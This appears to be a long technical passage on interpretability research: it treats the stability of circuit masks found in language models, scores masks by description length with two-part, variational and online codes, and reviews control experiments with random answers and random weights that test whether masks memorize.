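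The instability arises because each edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with EAP's estimates it was often larger than the mean. Edges near the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the sample of prompts changes, even if they don't store the answer to any prompt.

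They tentatively propose that a circuit must have an average overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, to be called stable. The number of bits needed to describe one resampled circuit given another at that overlap depends on the circuit's size. Two 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 Small that share 18 edges just meet the threshold, and describing one given the other takes about 37 bits. For 1,000-edge masks with an overlap of 0.8, it takes about 1,560 bits, nearly eight times the label bits of 200 two-choice prompts.

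A better scoring rule can remove some of the instability. EAP-IG gives every gradient on its path equal weight. Wu and colleagues instead weighted each gradient by how much the edge's value changed over that stretch of the path. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each. Their circuits overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG or more, and were comparably faithful. Where the overlap was higher, part of the variation under EAP-IG had come from its scoring rule.

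Discarding unstable edges is riskier. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored edges on ten samples of prompts and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI, and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, helped the task in some samples and hurt it in others. Keeping only edges whose scores were consistent across resamples raised GPT-2's task performance score on IOI from 2.93 to 3.19, but increased the distance from the full network's behaviour from 0.041 to 0.097. In Gemma-2, the same filter reduced that distance from 0.056 to 0.035. An edge whose score varies between samples may therefore still matter to the computation.

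Testing each mask on the other set's prompts gives more direct evidence about whether the differing edges store answers. If they do, each mask should do clearly better on the prompts used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues made a related comparison with circuits found on prompts with common or rare words. In five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, EAP-IG circuits were only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate on words from the frequency band used to find them than on words from other bands. So most of the differences between those circuits can't have been essential to answering prompts from one band.

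## Scoring a mask by description length

Description length combines the mask bits and the errors into one number, which makes it easier to compare a short mask that fits badly with a long mask that fits well. It is the total number of bits a sender needs to convey the target answers to a receiver who already has the prompts and the frozen network, including any bits spent on the mask. Voita and Titov use this total to score probes, and their method needs few changes to work for masks.

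### The three codes

Suppose sender and receiver already share a model that gives label y_i probability p(y_i | x_i) on input x_i. The labels then take

Σ log2(1/p(y_i | x_i))

bits. This sum is the labels' surprisal. But if the sender fitted the model to the labels, the receiver doesn't have it, so the code has to convey the model as well.

A two-part code sends the model's parameters θ first and then the labels:

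two-part length = L(θ) + Σ log2(1/p_θ(y_i | x_i))

L(θ) is the number of bits needed to send the parameters in a code that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. For ordinary networks this is usually far too many. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives the example of a network with a million 32-bit weights, which take about 200 times as many bits as the labels of the image dataset CIFAR-10 would take with no model.

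A variational code replaces the single setting of the parameters with a distribution β over settings, and measures how far β is from a prior α that both sides fixed in advance:

variational length = KL(β‖α) + average over θ drawn from β of Σ log2(1/p_θ(y_i | x_i))

A parameter whose exact value hardly matters can have a distribution close to the prior, so it adds few bits. The bits-back argument justifies the formula. The sender has to draw one θ from β and can use the bits of another message to choose it. After decoding the labels, the receiver can rerun the sender's fitting procedure to recover β, then read the other message from the θ that arrived. The sender can subtract those bits from the total because they carried the other message.

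An online code never sends the model. It is the block-by-block code that Perez and colleagues use, in which both sides retrain on the labels sent so far before each new block. They need the same random seed, so that their models match, and the first t labels use an even guess among the K possible answers:

online length = t log2 K + Σ over later labels of log2(1/p_prev(y_i | x_i))

Here p_prev is the model trained on all earlier blocks. The total is small if the model can learn to predict the labels from a few examples.

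### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested the variational and online codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probe was a small network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, which took ELMo's activations as input and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They trained it on about 950,000 words. For comparison, they ran a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang designed, in which each distinct word gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. The probe can only learn these tags by memorizing them.

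| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, kbits | Online code, kbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 of ELMo, the variational code took 163 kbits (thousands of bits) for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, which would suggest that ELMo encodes the real tags better. The probe's accuracy would suggest the opposite, since it was higher on the random tags. A likely reason is that layer 0 represents each word without its context. Context doesn't help predict the random tags, but real tags often depend on it, since a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb.

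Most of the difference came from the size of the probe. The variational method that Voita and Titov used also removes neurons the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, it left 33 and 49 neurons in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. A probe can reach high accuracy on random tags, but it has to store much more information to do so.

Codelength was also less sensitive than accuracy to the design of the probe. Voita and Titov tried ten probes of different depths and widths at layer 0. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but both codes were shorter for the real tags with all ten probes.

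### Two-part codes for masks

The two-part code suits masks much better than real-valued weights, because a list of zeros and ones has a short code. The total length is the bits needed to encode the mask plus the surprisal of the labels under the masked network, computed over the same candidate answers as the label bits.

Suppose the mask that keeps 26 of 144 heads reaches the loss at which Gao and colleagues stop pruning, about 0.22 bits per answer. The mask takes 94.6 bits, k takes 7.2, and the 200 labels take 43. The total is 145 bits, compared with 200 for sending the labels with no mask. At the same loss, the total for the mask that keeps 1,000 of 32,000 edges would be about 6,470 bits. The edge mask would need about 8,200 prompts to match the length of sending the labels with no mask, while the head mask needs 130.

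The total can also help choose the number of units to keep. Suppose three searches return head masks with these surprisals:

| Heads kept | Bits for the mask and k | Surprisal of 200 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 120 | 177 |
| 26 | 102 | 43 | 145 |
| 50 | 137 | 20 | 157 |

The 50-head mask fits best, but the 24 extra heads take 35 more bits to specify and save only 23 bits on the labels.

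Unlike an error count, surprisal depends on how confident the masked network is. Suppose the network is right on 190 of 200 prompts and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9%. Each of the ten mistakes then takes about 10 bits to correct, and the labels take about 100 bits in total. If the network gave its chosen answer 95%, matching its actual accuracy, the labels would take only about 57 bits. The sender can reduce the overconfidence by dividing all the logits by a constant. Picking the constant from a shared list of 16 values takes 4 bits and would save about 43 bits on the labels.

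Computing this code for an existing mask takes a single pass over the prompts, so anyone with a published mask and its discovery prompts can do it. Finding the shortest total takes more work because it requires repeating the search at several sparsities.

### Variational codes for masks

In the variational code, the sender describes a random mask that keeps unit i with probability q_i, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds. The prior keeps every unit with the same probability p. The model part of the code length is the KL divergence between the mask distribution and the prior, and the label part is the average surprisal of the labels over masks drawn using the q_i.

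As the gates harden, every q_i approaches 0 or 1. If k of them approach 1 and p is k/N, the divergence approaches N·H(k/N), which is 98.1 bits for the head mask and 6,420 bits for the edge mask. The variational code then becomes a two-part code that sends each mask entry separately.

The variational code is shorter only when some gates stay undecided. Suppose 20 heads are always on, 112 are always off and 12 are on half the time, so the average mask keeps 26. With p = 26/144, a head that is always on takes 2.47 bits, one that is always off takes 0.29, and an undecided one takes 0.38. The mask takes 86 bits, 12 fewer than a definite mask that keeps 26 heads. If the random choices raise the labels' surprisal from 43 to 50 bits, and specifying p takes 7 bits, the whole message takes 143 bits, 2 fewer than the two-part code.

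Independent gates cannot save bits on every choice that makes no difference. Suppose two heads do the same job and the circuit needs only one of them. Leaving both gates at 50% saves 2 bits, but both heads are then off a quarter of the time. If the network can only guess without them, this adds about 39 bits to the average surprisal. An optimizer would get a shorter total description by using the 2 bits to specify one head, even though either would work. A distribution that linked the two gates could avoid this problem, but it would be harder to fit.

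Most methods use hard-concrete gates, which can take values between 0 and 1. A prior that allows only 0 and 1 gives the values in between no probability, which makes the divergence infinite. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) uses a prior with the same three parts as the gate: a chance of being exactly 0, a chance of being exactly 1, and a spread of values in between. It also gives a formula for the divergence between the gate and this prior. A simpler option is to convert each gate to a probability of being on after training, then measure the surprisal with masks of zeros and ones drawn from those probabilities, because fractional gates would give the length of a different code.

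This code requires a new search with the divergence in the loss, followed by several passes over the prompts, each with a newly sampled mask. Voita and Titov had to rebuild their probe to make its weights random. Most methods for learning masks already use random gates, so they need fewer changes.

### Online codes for masks

With the online code, sender and receiver refit the mask on growing blocks of prompts. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, which would be a fifth of a prompt here, so small prompt sets need a coarser schedule. The bits per label in this example are hypothetical:

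| Prompts used to fit the mask | Labels it encodes | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–8 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 8 | 9–16 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 16 | 17–32 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 32 | 33–64 | 0.6 | 19 |
| 64 | 65–128 | 0.4 | 26 |
| 128 | 129–200 | 0.3 | 22 |

The total is about 98 bits. The calculation doesn't depend on N or k, so the total would be the same for heads, edges or single weights if the masks predicted equally well. An edge mask that takes 6,414 bits to specify can therefore compress 200 labels with this code, which is impossible with the two-part code.

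Each block is in effect a held-out test of the mask fitted on the blocks before it. Like any held-out test, it is weaker when it repeats cases from the earlier blocks. Putting all prompts that share a case in the same block prevents this.

The online code also gives a rough estimate of how much the mask learned. Blier and Ollivier subtract the surprisal of all the labels under the final model from the online length, and interpret the difference as the information the model's parameters contain about the labels. If the labels have a surprisal of 43 bits under the mask fitted on all 200 prompts, the difference is 55 bits. This is far below the edge mask's capacity, and we can compute it without describing the mask.

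Masks fitted on very few prompts can predict worse than an even guess, as in the second row of the table, and the total may take many more labels to recover. Blier and Ollivier observed this with a large image network on CIFAR-10. The network predicted new labels better than an even guess after 1,000 images, but its running total did not fall below the even guess's until 5,000. They reduce the problem by switching between models as the data arrive. For masks, the sender could use one bit per block to say whether the next labels are coded with the mask's predictions or an even guess. In the example this would add 5 bits and save only about 2, but it would be worth doing if the mask fitted on 8 prompts needed 3 bits per label.

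The example requires five searches, or six with the final mask, and averaging over five orderings of the prompts raises that to 25 or 30. The sender and receiver must follow the same search procedure, including the random seed and a stopping rule that uses only labels already sent. If an experimenter tunes the search on all 200 prompts and then computes the online length, the receiver has information that the length doesn't include.

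### Reading a sparsity penalty as a price

Most searches already minimize something close to a description length. In the objective that Louizos and colleagues start from, the loss is the average surprisal over n prompts, in natural-log units, plus a penalty λ for each kept unit:

(1/n) Σ ln(1/p(y_i | x_i)) + λk

Multiplying by n and dividing by ln 2 changes the scale but not which mask is best, and gives

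Σ log2(1/p(y_i | x_i)) + (λn/ln 2) × k

The first term is the surprisal in bits, so each kept unit adds λn/ln 2 bits. Keeping a unit lowers the loss only if it reduces the total surprisal over all n prompts by more than that.

With 200 prompts and λ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.29 bits per unit. With 10,000 prompts and the same λ, it is 14.4 bits. Values of λ from experiments with different numbers of prompts are therefore not comparable. In the online code, where the fitting set grows from 8 to 128 prompts, a fixed λ would make the penalty per unit 16 times as large for the last mask as for the first. Setting λ to a constant divided by n keeps the penalty the same. Here n is the number of different prompts, not the batch size or the number of training steps.

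The prior determines what the price should be. For a gate that is on with probability q, the KL divergence can be written as

q × log2((1 − p)/p) + log2(1/(1 − p)) − H(q)

The first term adds bits for each kept unit, the second is the same for every mask, and the third subtracts bits for each undecided gate. With p = 1/32, each kept edge adds 4.95 bits, which corresponds to λ = 0.017 for 200 prompts. At λ = 0.001, the search would keep many edges that save fewer bits than it takes to specify them.

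A search with the right penalty per kept edge can still report the wrong total, because the penalty leaves out the other two terms. For the edge mask, the penalty accounts for 4,954 of the 6,420 bits. The remaining 1,466 come from the 0.0458 bits that each of the 32,000 edges adds, kept or not. These bits don't affect which edges to keep at a fixed p, but they are part of the description length.

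Louizos and colleagues derive their penalty differently. They train the weights along with the gates, and λ represents the information in each kept weight. They drop the divergence between the gates and their prior, but note that anyone interested in the gates' uncertainty should restore it. In a frozen network, the kept weights contain no new information, so that divergence is the model's entire description length.

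Two older rules for choosing between models, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, also correspond to particular values of λ. The Akaike criterion adds a penalty of 1.44 bits for each kept unit, and the Bayesian criterion adds ½ log2 n bits, or 3.8 bits for 200 prompts. Neither penalty depends on N, because both account for fitting a parameter's value but not for specifying which of the N units to keep.

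Some methods don't state the penalty per edge in bits, so it has to be calculated. Cao and colleagues average the penalty over the N units, so with n prompts the penalty per unit is λn/(N ln 2) bits. For 32,000 edges and 200 prompts, λ would have to be about 550 to reach 4.95 bits. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target sparsity instead of an explicit penalty, but the implied penalty can be estimated by comparing two targets. If going from 1,000 to 1,100 edges lowers the surprisal by 30 bits, the extra edges save 0.3 bits each, far less than it takes to specify them. Their loss is a KL divergence from the full network's predictions, so the surprisal of the labels has to be computed separately.

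### When a mask compresses the answers

A mask compresses the answers if its total description length is below the label bits. Storing answers in the mask cannot do this, because each stored answer adds, on average, as many bits to the mask as it saves on the labels.

Blier and Ollivier prove the general result that if n labels are independent and uniformly random, then with probability at least 1 − 2^−δ, any given code needs at least n log2 K − δ − 1 bits to send them. As with masks, there are too few short codewords to cover more than a small fraction of the possible label lists. The head mask's total of 145 bits is 55 below the label bits. With random labels, a total that low would occur less than once in 10^16 tries.

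Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on MNIST to minimize the variational codelength. With random labels, which networks can fit perfectly under ordinary training, the total codelength settled at what guessing uniformly among the classes would give, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, the total was well below that, and about half of it was information in the weights.

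This test improves on the earlier inequality, mask bits + n·H(e) < n, because it uses the masked network's probabilities instead of only counting errors. It also applies to variational and online codes. But a mask whose total is below the label bits may still have stored some exceptions. For example, it could save a net 55 bits with a rule and use another 45 bits to store exceptions that save only 45, and the total would still be 55 below the label bits.

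When prompts share a shortcut, the label bits must be counted after using that shortcut. If the first name is the answer to all 200 IOI prompts, the labels take 3 bits, and a total of 145 bits no longer compresses them. Repeated cases also lower the count. Encoding Voita and Titov's random tags with an even guess among 45 tags would take over 5,000 kbits, while the probe's code took only 267 kbits at layer 0. The probe had memorized the tags, but it could reuse each one every time the word appeared. Most of the saving would disappear if the baseline counted one random tag per distinct word.

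A total above the label bits is much weaker evidence, because it may mean that the mask memorized, that there were too few prompts for any mask of that size, or that the code was a poor choice.

### Dependence on the prior and the code

Louizos and colleagues mention a prior in which gates are on 10% of the time. With that prior, the mask of 1,000 edges takes 8,034 bits instead of 6,420, because the prior expects 3,200 edges. The 26-head mask takes 104 bits instead of 98. A prior fixed before anyone saw the answers can make the total too long, but it cannot make random answers compressible. If a mask compresses under one such prior, the result is still valid even if the mask fails under another. Trying many priors and reporting the shortest total requires extra bits to specify which one was used.

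Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for codes that avoid an arbitrary prior. They build on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A universal two-part code gives every computable model a codelength within a constant of the length of its shortest program. The code's shortest total length is therefore at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code, whatever the dataset. They prove that a family of codes for transformers approaches this guarantee as the transformers grow.

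The guarantee is of little use for a typical circuit. The constant doesn't depend on the data, but it could easily exceed 200 bits, which would swamp the comparison with the label bits. Masks on a frozen network also don't form a universal code, because they can't make the network compute every possible function.

The choice of code can matter as much as the choice of prior. Blier and Ollivier found large gaps on image labels:

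| Dataset | Even guess, kbits | Variational code, kbits | Online code, kbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 |
| MNIST | 199 | 22.2 | 4.1 |

(For MNIST, their text gives the variational length as 24.1 kbits.) The gap surprised them because variational training minimizes the variational codelength. They suggest that the optimizer may have failed to find the best distribution, or that independent Gaussian weights may be too restrictive to approximate it. Even the ideal Bayesian code, which the variational code approximates, may be longer than the online one. They consider the prior an unlikely cause, since several priors gave similar results.

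Voita and Titov found no such gap. On part-of-speech tags, their variational code was slightly shorter than the online code at every layer. They speculate that the earlier result came from the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used. In one case, though, their two codes ranked models in opposite orders. They compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code took 56.8 kbits for the trained model and 54.3 for the random one, while the online code took 55 and 65.

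Every valid code gives an upper limit on the shortest possible description, so when codes give different lengths, the shortest is the best estimate. For a mask over attention heads, it is sensible to try the two-part code first because its length takes almost no work to compute. For a mask over edges or weights, the two-part code will almost always exceed the label bits, and the online code is more likely to detect compression. Specifying which of the three codes was used takes 1.6 bits.

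### Description length as a training objective

Some recent research uses description length to train networks instead of scoring them afterwards. Shaw and colleagues trained a transformer to determine whether a binary string contains an even or odd number of ones, using a variational code as the loss. They also compiled a program for the task directly into a transformer's weights. Both networks classified every training string correctly. The compiled network took 870 bits to describe and was also correct on all the longer test strings. The network trained from random weights took 2.8 million bits and was correct on only 60% of them.

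The better solution therefore scored much better on the objective, but the optimizer did not find it. The same could happen with a mask, so a long total description length may reflect a poor search. One check is to compute the total for a circuit that researchers found by hand. If that total is shorter than the learned mask's, the search missed a better-scoring circuit.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, also start from known solutions. They took small recurrent networks that solve simple formal languages perfectly and continued training them under different penalties. On the language of correctly matched brackets of two kinds, a network trained with a description-length penalty ended with a test loss 2% above the best possible value, and its description shrank from 579 to 327 bits. With a penalty on the absolute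 size of the weights (L1), test loss ended 16% above the best possible value and the description ended at 1,629 bits. That network's training loss was 5% below the value for the true language, a sign that it had overfitted the training sample.

Abudy and colleagues argue that sparsity alone cannot prevent memorization, because a network could in principle store an entire dataset in the digits of a single weight. A mask of zeros and ones on a frozen network can store information only in which units it keeps, so a sparsity penalty with the right coefficient comes close to a true description length. Fractional gates could store data in their digits, as weights can. Masks are also easier to optimize, because random gates allow gradient descent on the variational code. Abudy and colleagues' description length has no usable gradient, so they had to search by random mutation and selection.

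Braun and colleagues apply the principle to a different object. Their method, which splits a network's weights into C components, tries to minimize the number of bits needed to describe which components are active on each input. Naming an active component takes log2 C bits, and describing its activity takes a further α bits for each unit of rank, a measure of how many independent directions its weight matrices use:

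bits for input x = Σ over active components of (log2 C + α × rank)

With 1,000 components and α = 8, five active components of rank 1 take about 90 bits. Merging two of them saves 10 bits on each input where both are active, because the pair needs only one name, but adds 8 bits on each input where only one is needed. The value of α therefore determines how finely the method divides the network.

A learned mask is one list of components for the whole set of prompts, while this code makes a new list for each input. If the same five components were active on all 200 prompts, a single mask could list them once in 43 bits, but the per-input code would list them 200 times. The per-input code works better when different prompts use different mechanisms, because a single mask would have to keep the components for all of those mechanisms.

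The two codes also describe different things. A mask's description length measures how well it compresses the answers, and the masked network may compute them in a way the full network never does. Braun and colleagues require the components to reproduce the network's own weights and outputs. They sometimes train the components to match its internal activations as well, because otherwise the method could find a different computation with the same output. Neither the number of active components nor the rank has a usable gradient, so they train on approximations of the ideal code. So far they have tested the method only on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

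## Control runs that test for memorization

The mask bits limit how much a mask could have memorized, and a short description length can show that it did better than memorizing. Both may be inconclusive for a mask over edges or weights, but control runs provide more evidence. In each run, the experimenter changes one part of the original experiment, such as the answers or the network's weights, and checks whether the result changes as it should.

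### Random answers

If the answers are random, a mask can fit them only by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang's control task, which Voita and Titov also ran, used this idea on probes. For a mask with two-choice prompts, the procedure is:

1. Take a small set of prompts, say 25, with no two from the same case.
2. Flip a coin for each prompt to decide which of its two candidate answers counts as right.
3. Fit a mask to these answers with the same units, sparsity, ablation method and optimizer settings as in the original search.
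4. Measure the mask's accuracy on those same prompts.
5. Double the number of prompts and repeat until accuracy falls well short of 100%, averaging over several sets of coin flips.

The largest set that the mask fits perfectly gives a measured capacity in bits, which can stand beside the mask bits. Imperfect fits are informative too. A mask that gets a share e of n random answers wrong, on average, has stored at least n(1 − H(e)) bits about them. The accuracies in this example for the 26-head mask are hypothetical:

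| Prompts with random answers | Accuracy | Bits stored, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 100 | 92% | 60 |
| 200 | 78% | 48 |
| 400 | 69% | 43 |

The best reading is 60 bits, compared with 94.6 mask bits. The control adds little for heads because the counting bound already implies that no family of that size could get much more than 88% of 200 random answers right. But the bound allows the edge mask to fit all the random answers. If the edge search also stalled at 78% on them, its 6,414 bits would be a poor reason to suspect that it had memorized the real answers.

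As in the LoRA experiment described earlier, larger sets are harder for the optimizer to fit, so a measured capacity is only a lower limit, and longer training may raise the measured value.

How the experimenter randomizes the answers affects how hard the control task is. Shuffling the answers among IOI prompts would often make the target a name that isn't in the prompt, and producing such a name is harder than anything the original mask had to do. Picking one of the prompt's two names by coin flip avoids this. For pronouns, shuffling works well and preserves the shares of "he" and "she". If the original search looked for a mask that matched the full network's probabilities, the experimenter can swap the probabilities of the two names on a random half of the prompts.

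Equivalent prompts should get the same random answer. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) took this precaution in an experiment on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number. It gave a + b and b + a the same random label, so the 12,769 pairs had only 6,441 independent labels to memorize. With 113 possible answers, that is about 44,000 bits instead of 87,000. Larger networks memorized more of the labels, and the results hardly varied between seeds, but the experiment trained all the weights rather than a mask.

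Random answers may also be harder to store than exceptions to a rule. GPT-2 Small already favors the right name on IOI prompts, so a coin-flip target contradicts that preference about half the time. A mask that can't reverse the preference on 100 prompts might still reverse it on a few. To test this, the experimenter can reverse only 20 of the 200 real answers. A mask that fits all 200 resulting targets has stored about 90 bits, the number needed to specify which answers were reversed, while a mask that misses exactly those 20 has stored none of the exceptions. Kumar and colleagues' noisy-data experiments resemble this test, though they also trained the weights.

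No published study of circuit masks appears to report a random-answer control. The nonsensical pronoun task comes closest, but its replacement answers follow a fixed rule, so a mask could fit them without memorizing.

Researchers use random labels to measure the capacity of whole networks. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give every training example an extra random label and attach an output layer, at any chosen depth, to predict it. They treat the layer's accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best member of a family of classifiers can match random labels. With two possible labels and a best average accuracy of a, the complexity is 2a − 1.

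This quantity gives another limit on the gap between true error and discovery error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(2a − 1) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose masks with 1,000 of 32,000 edges can get at most 60% of 2,000 random answers right. With δ = 0.05, the gap is then at most 23 percentage points, whereas the Occam bound gives no limit for this mask at 2,000 prompts. However, a has to be the accuracy of the best mask in the family. An optimizer may miss that mask, so a limit computed from a control run is only an estimate.

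A search that can fit random answers hasn't necessarily memorized the real ones. Becker and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that reduced memorization, and generalization improved in some experiments and got worse in others. A random-answer run also can't detect shortcuts such as "say the first name", because choosing the answers by coin flip removes both the shortcut and the task.

### Random weights

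The second control keeps the real answers and replaces the network's weights with random ones. The randomized network contains no learned mechanism, so a mask that performs the task on it must have either memorized the answers or assembled a mechanism from random parts. Accuracy on fresh prompts should fall to chance if the mask memorized the answers and stay high if it assembled a mechanism that generalizes.

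*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks, which is the general reason for such a control. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis.

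Cao and colleagues ran the control on BERT with subnetwork probing, their method of learning a mask to find out what linguistic information a network contains. They used three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on; dependency parsing, which finds the word that each word depends on grammatically; and named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organizations. For comparison, they trained an MLP probe, a network with one hidden layer that reads BERT's output, and also fine-tuned all of BERT's weights.

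They reset BERT in two ways. One randomized the encoder, the stack of layers that combines information across words, but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The other randomized both. The masks in this comparison covered neurons, and the scores are percentages:

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Encoder and embeddings reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
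| | MLP probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Dependency parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Named entities | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | MLP probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

The clearest result is for dependency parsing, where resetting the encoder lowered the mask's score by 33 points. Most of what the mask used on the trained network must therefore have come from training. The drop was only 6 points for part-of-speech tagging. Cao and colleagues expected a small drop on tasks that depend mainly on the word itself, because the trained embeddings still identify the word. The control is therefore a weak test of the encoder on tasks that hardly need it.

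Cao and colleagues also conclude that the mask was much less able than the MLP probe to learn parsing and entity recognition on its own. Their scores support this for entity recognition with everything reset, where the mask scored 31 and the MLP probe 53. The evidence is weaker for parsing, where the two differed by 3 points with everything reset and scored almost the same with only the encoder reset. On part-of-speech tagging, the mask did slightly better than the MLP probe on both reset networks.

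In a second experiment, they varied the size of the mask on the trained network. They used the nine grain sizes mentioned earlier, counting one bit per entry:

| What one mask entry switches | Bits |
|---|---|
| A whole matrix | 72 |
| 192 neurons | 288 |
| 24 neurons | 2,304 |
| 6 neurons | 9,216 |
| One neuron | 55,296 |
| 192 weights | 221,184 |
| 24 weights | 1.8 million |
| 6 weights | 7.1 million |
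| One weight | 42 million |

On part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, the mask was highly accurate even at 72 bits. When the MLP probe was shrunk by restricting the rank of its hidden layer, its accuracy fell steeply at around 20,000 bits. At any given number of bits, the mask was more accurate than the probe, even counting only one bit for each of the probe's real-valued parameters.

The 72 bits leave out the trained classification head. For part-of-speech tagging, this head is a linear layer that takes BERT's 768 output values for a word and gives a score for each tag. With 17 tags it has about 13,000 weights, so even at one bit per weight it would add about 180 times as many bits as the mask. The result therefore doesn't show that 72 bits of task information were enough. The comparison with the MLP probe is still fair, because the probe has the same head.

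The head also makes the scores on the reset networks harder to interpret, because it can learn from random features without the mask. The main comparison has no row for a head trained on an unmasked network. Adding that row would show how much of the 71.5% on part-of-speech tagging came from the mask.

The positions of the kept weights are a further check. Cao and colleagues pruned as heavily as they could while staying within 10% of fine-tuning's accuracy, then counted the kept weights in each layer. The masks spread evenly over the layers of the reset encoder but concentrated in certain layers of the trained one. These layers were lowest for parts of speech and highest for named entities, the same order that earlier probing research had found.

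Conmy and colleagues removed the head, so their reset control tests the mask alone. They trained masks to match the original network's predictions on the induction task, where the network should predict B after a sequence such as A B … A. The network had two layers of eight attention heads each. To reset it, they shuffled the weights within each layer's attention matrices, which destroys the network's function but preserves features such as the average size of its activations.

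All three search methods that Conmy and colleagues tried came much closer to the original predictions on the trained network than on the shuffled one. But subnetwork probing could also improve its fit on the shuffled network, clearly with zero ablation and to some extent with counterfactual ablation. So could a method that ranks heads by importance and keeps the top ones. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone than the third to finding circuits that don't exist.

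A reset network can score above chance for reasons other than memorization. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for interpretable features in three language models and in untrained copies of them. The untrained copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where chance is 0.50, because random layers partly preserve the similarities between input words. The study counted a feature as found if it scored 0.75 or more, and by that standard it found none of 175 features in two of the untrained copies and 11 in the third. The baseline for a mask should therefore be its score on a reset network rather than chance. The study used only one random seed, so this baseline should ideally be averaged over several resets.

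The control's main weakness is that a random network has few useful components to combine. A trained language model contains units that respond to names, gender and word order, and a mask can combine them in ways the full network doesn't. So a search that fails on random weights might still build a mechanism from trained ones.

### Masks that learn new tasks

To test whether the search can assemble a mechanism from parts of the trained network rather than locate an existing one, the experimenter can fit a mask for a task the full network doesn't perform. For IOI prompts, the target could be whichever of the two names comes first in the alphabet, provided the full network shows no such preference. If a mask the same size as the one for the real task learns this and works on new names, the search can assemble mechanisms, and its success on the real task is weaker evidence that it located one.

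Large masks can certainly do this. Mallya and colleagues started from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on photographs of objects, and learned a separate mask over its weights for each of five new datasets. They compared the test error with two alternatives, one that trained only a new final layer and one that fine-tuned a separate copy of the network:

| Dataset | New final layer only | Mask and new final layer | Fine-tuned network |
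|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 36.5% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Cars | 54.7% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Flowers | 20.0% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Paintings, by artist | 49.5% | 29.9% | 29.8% |
| Sketches | 58.5% | 22.7% | 23.5% |

The first column shows how well the final layer could do alone, a comparison that Cao and colleagues' reset experiment lacks. On cars, the mask removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors.

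These masks also show that a large bit count doesn't prove memorization. The flower dataset has 2,040 training images in 102 classes, which gives about 13,600 bits of labels. At one bit per weight, the mask has about 134 million bits, nearly 10,000 times as many. It still classified 93% of the test images correctly.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) obtained similar results with text in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*. They masked the weights of BERT and two related models on eleven tasks, including sentiment classification and reading comprehension, and reported performance comparable to fine-tuning. They randomly initialized the final classification layer and masked it without training its weights, so the masks contain everything the procedure learned from the data.

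Their results also suggest that the masks depended on what the models had already learned. In four tasks, BERT did badly when the initial mask removed 95% of the weights, but generally did well when it removed 3% to 10%. Circuit masks are usually much sparser, so these experiments don't show that a model could learn a new task equally well through a typical circuit mask.

A learned mask can make a wide network classify images even when its weights are random. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) learned which units to keep for MNIST in a random-weight network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units. The mask kept about 4,530 units, and the masked network reached 91.9% accuracy on test images.

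That mask takes about 9,900 bits, while the labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images take about 199,000 bits. If the mask's training error was close to its test error of 8%, the mask and a list of its mistakes would together take about 50,000 bits. The mask would then pass the counting test by a wide margin, even though the random network contained no mechanism to find.

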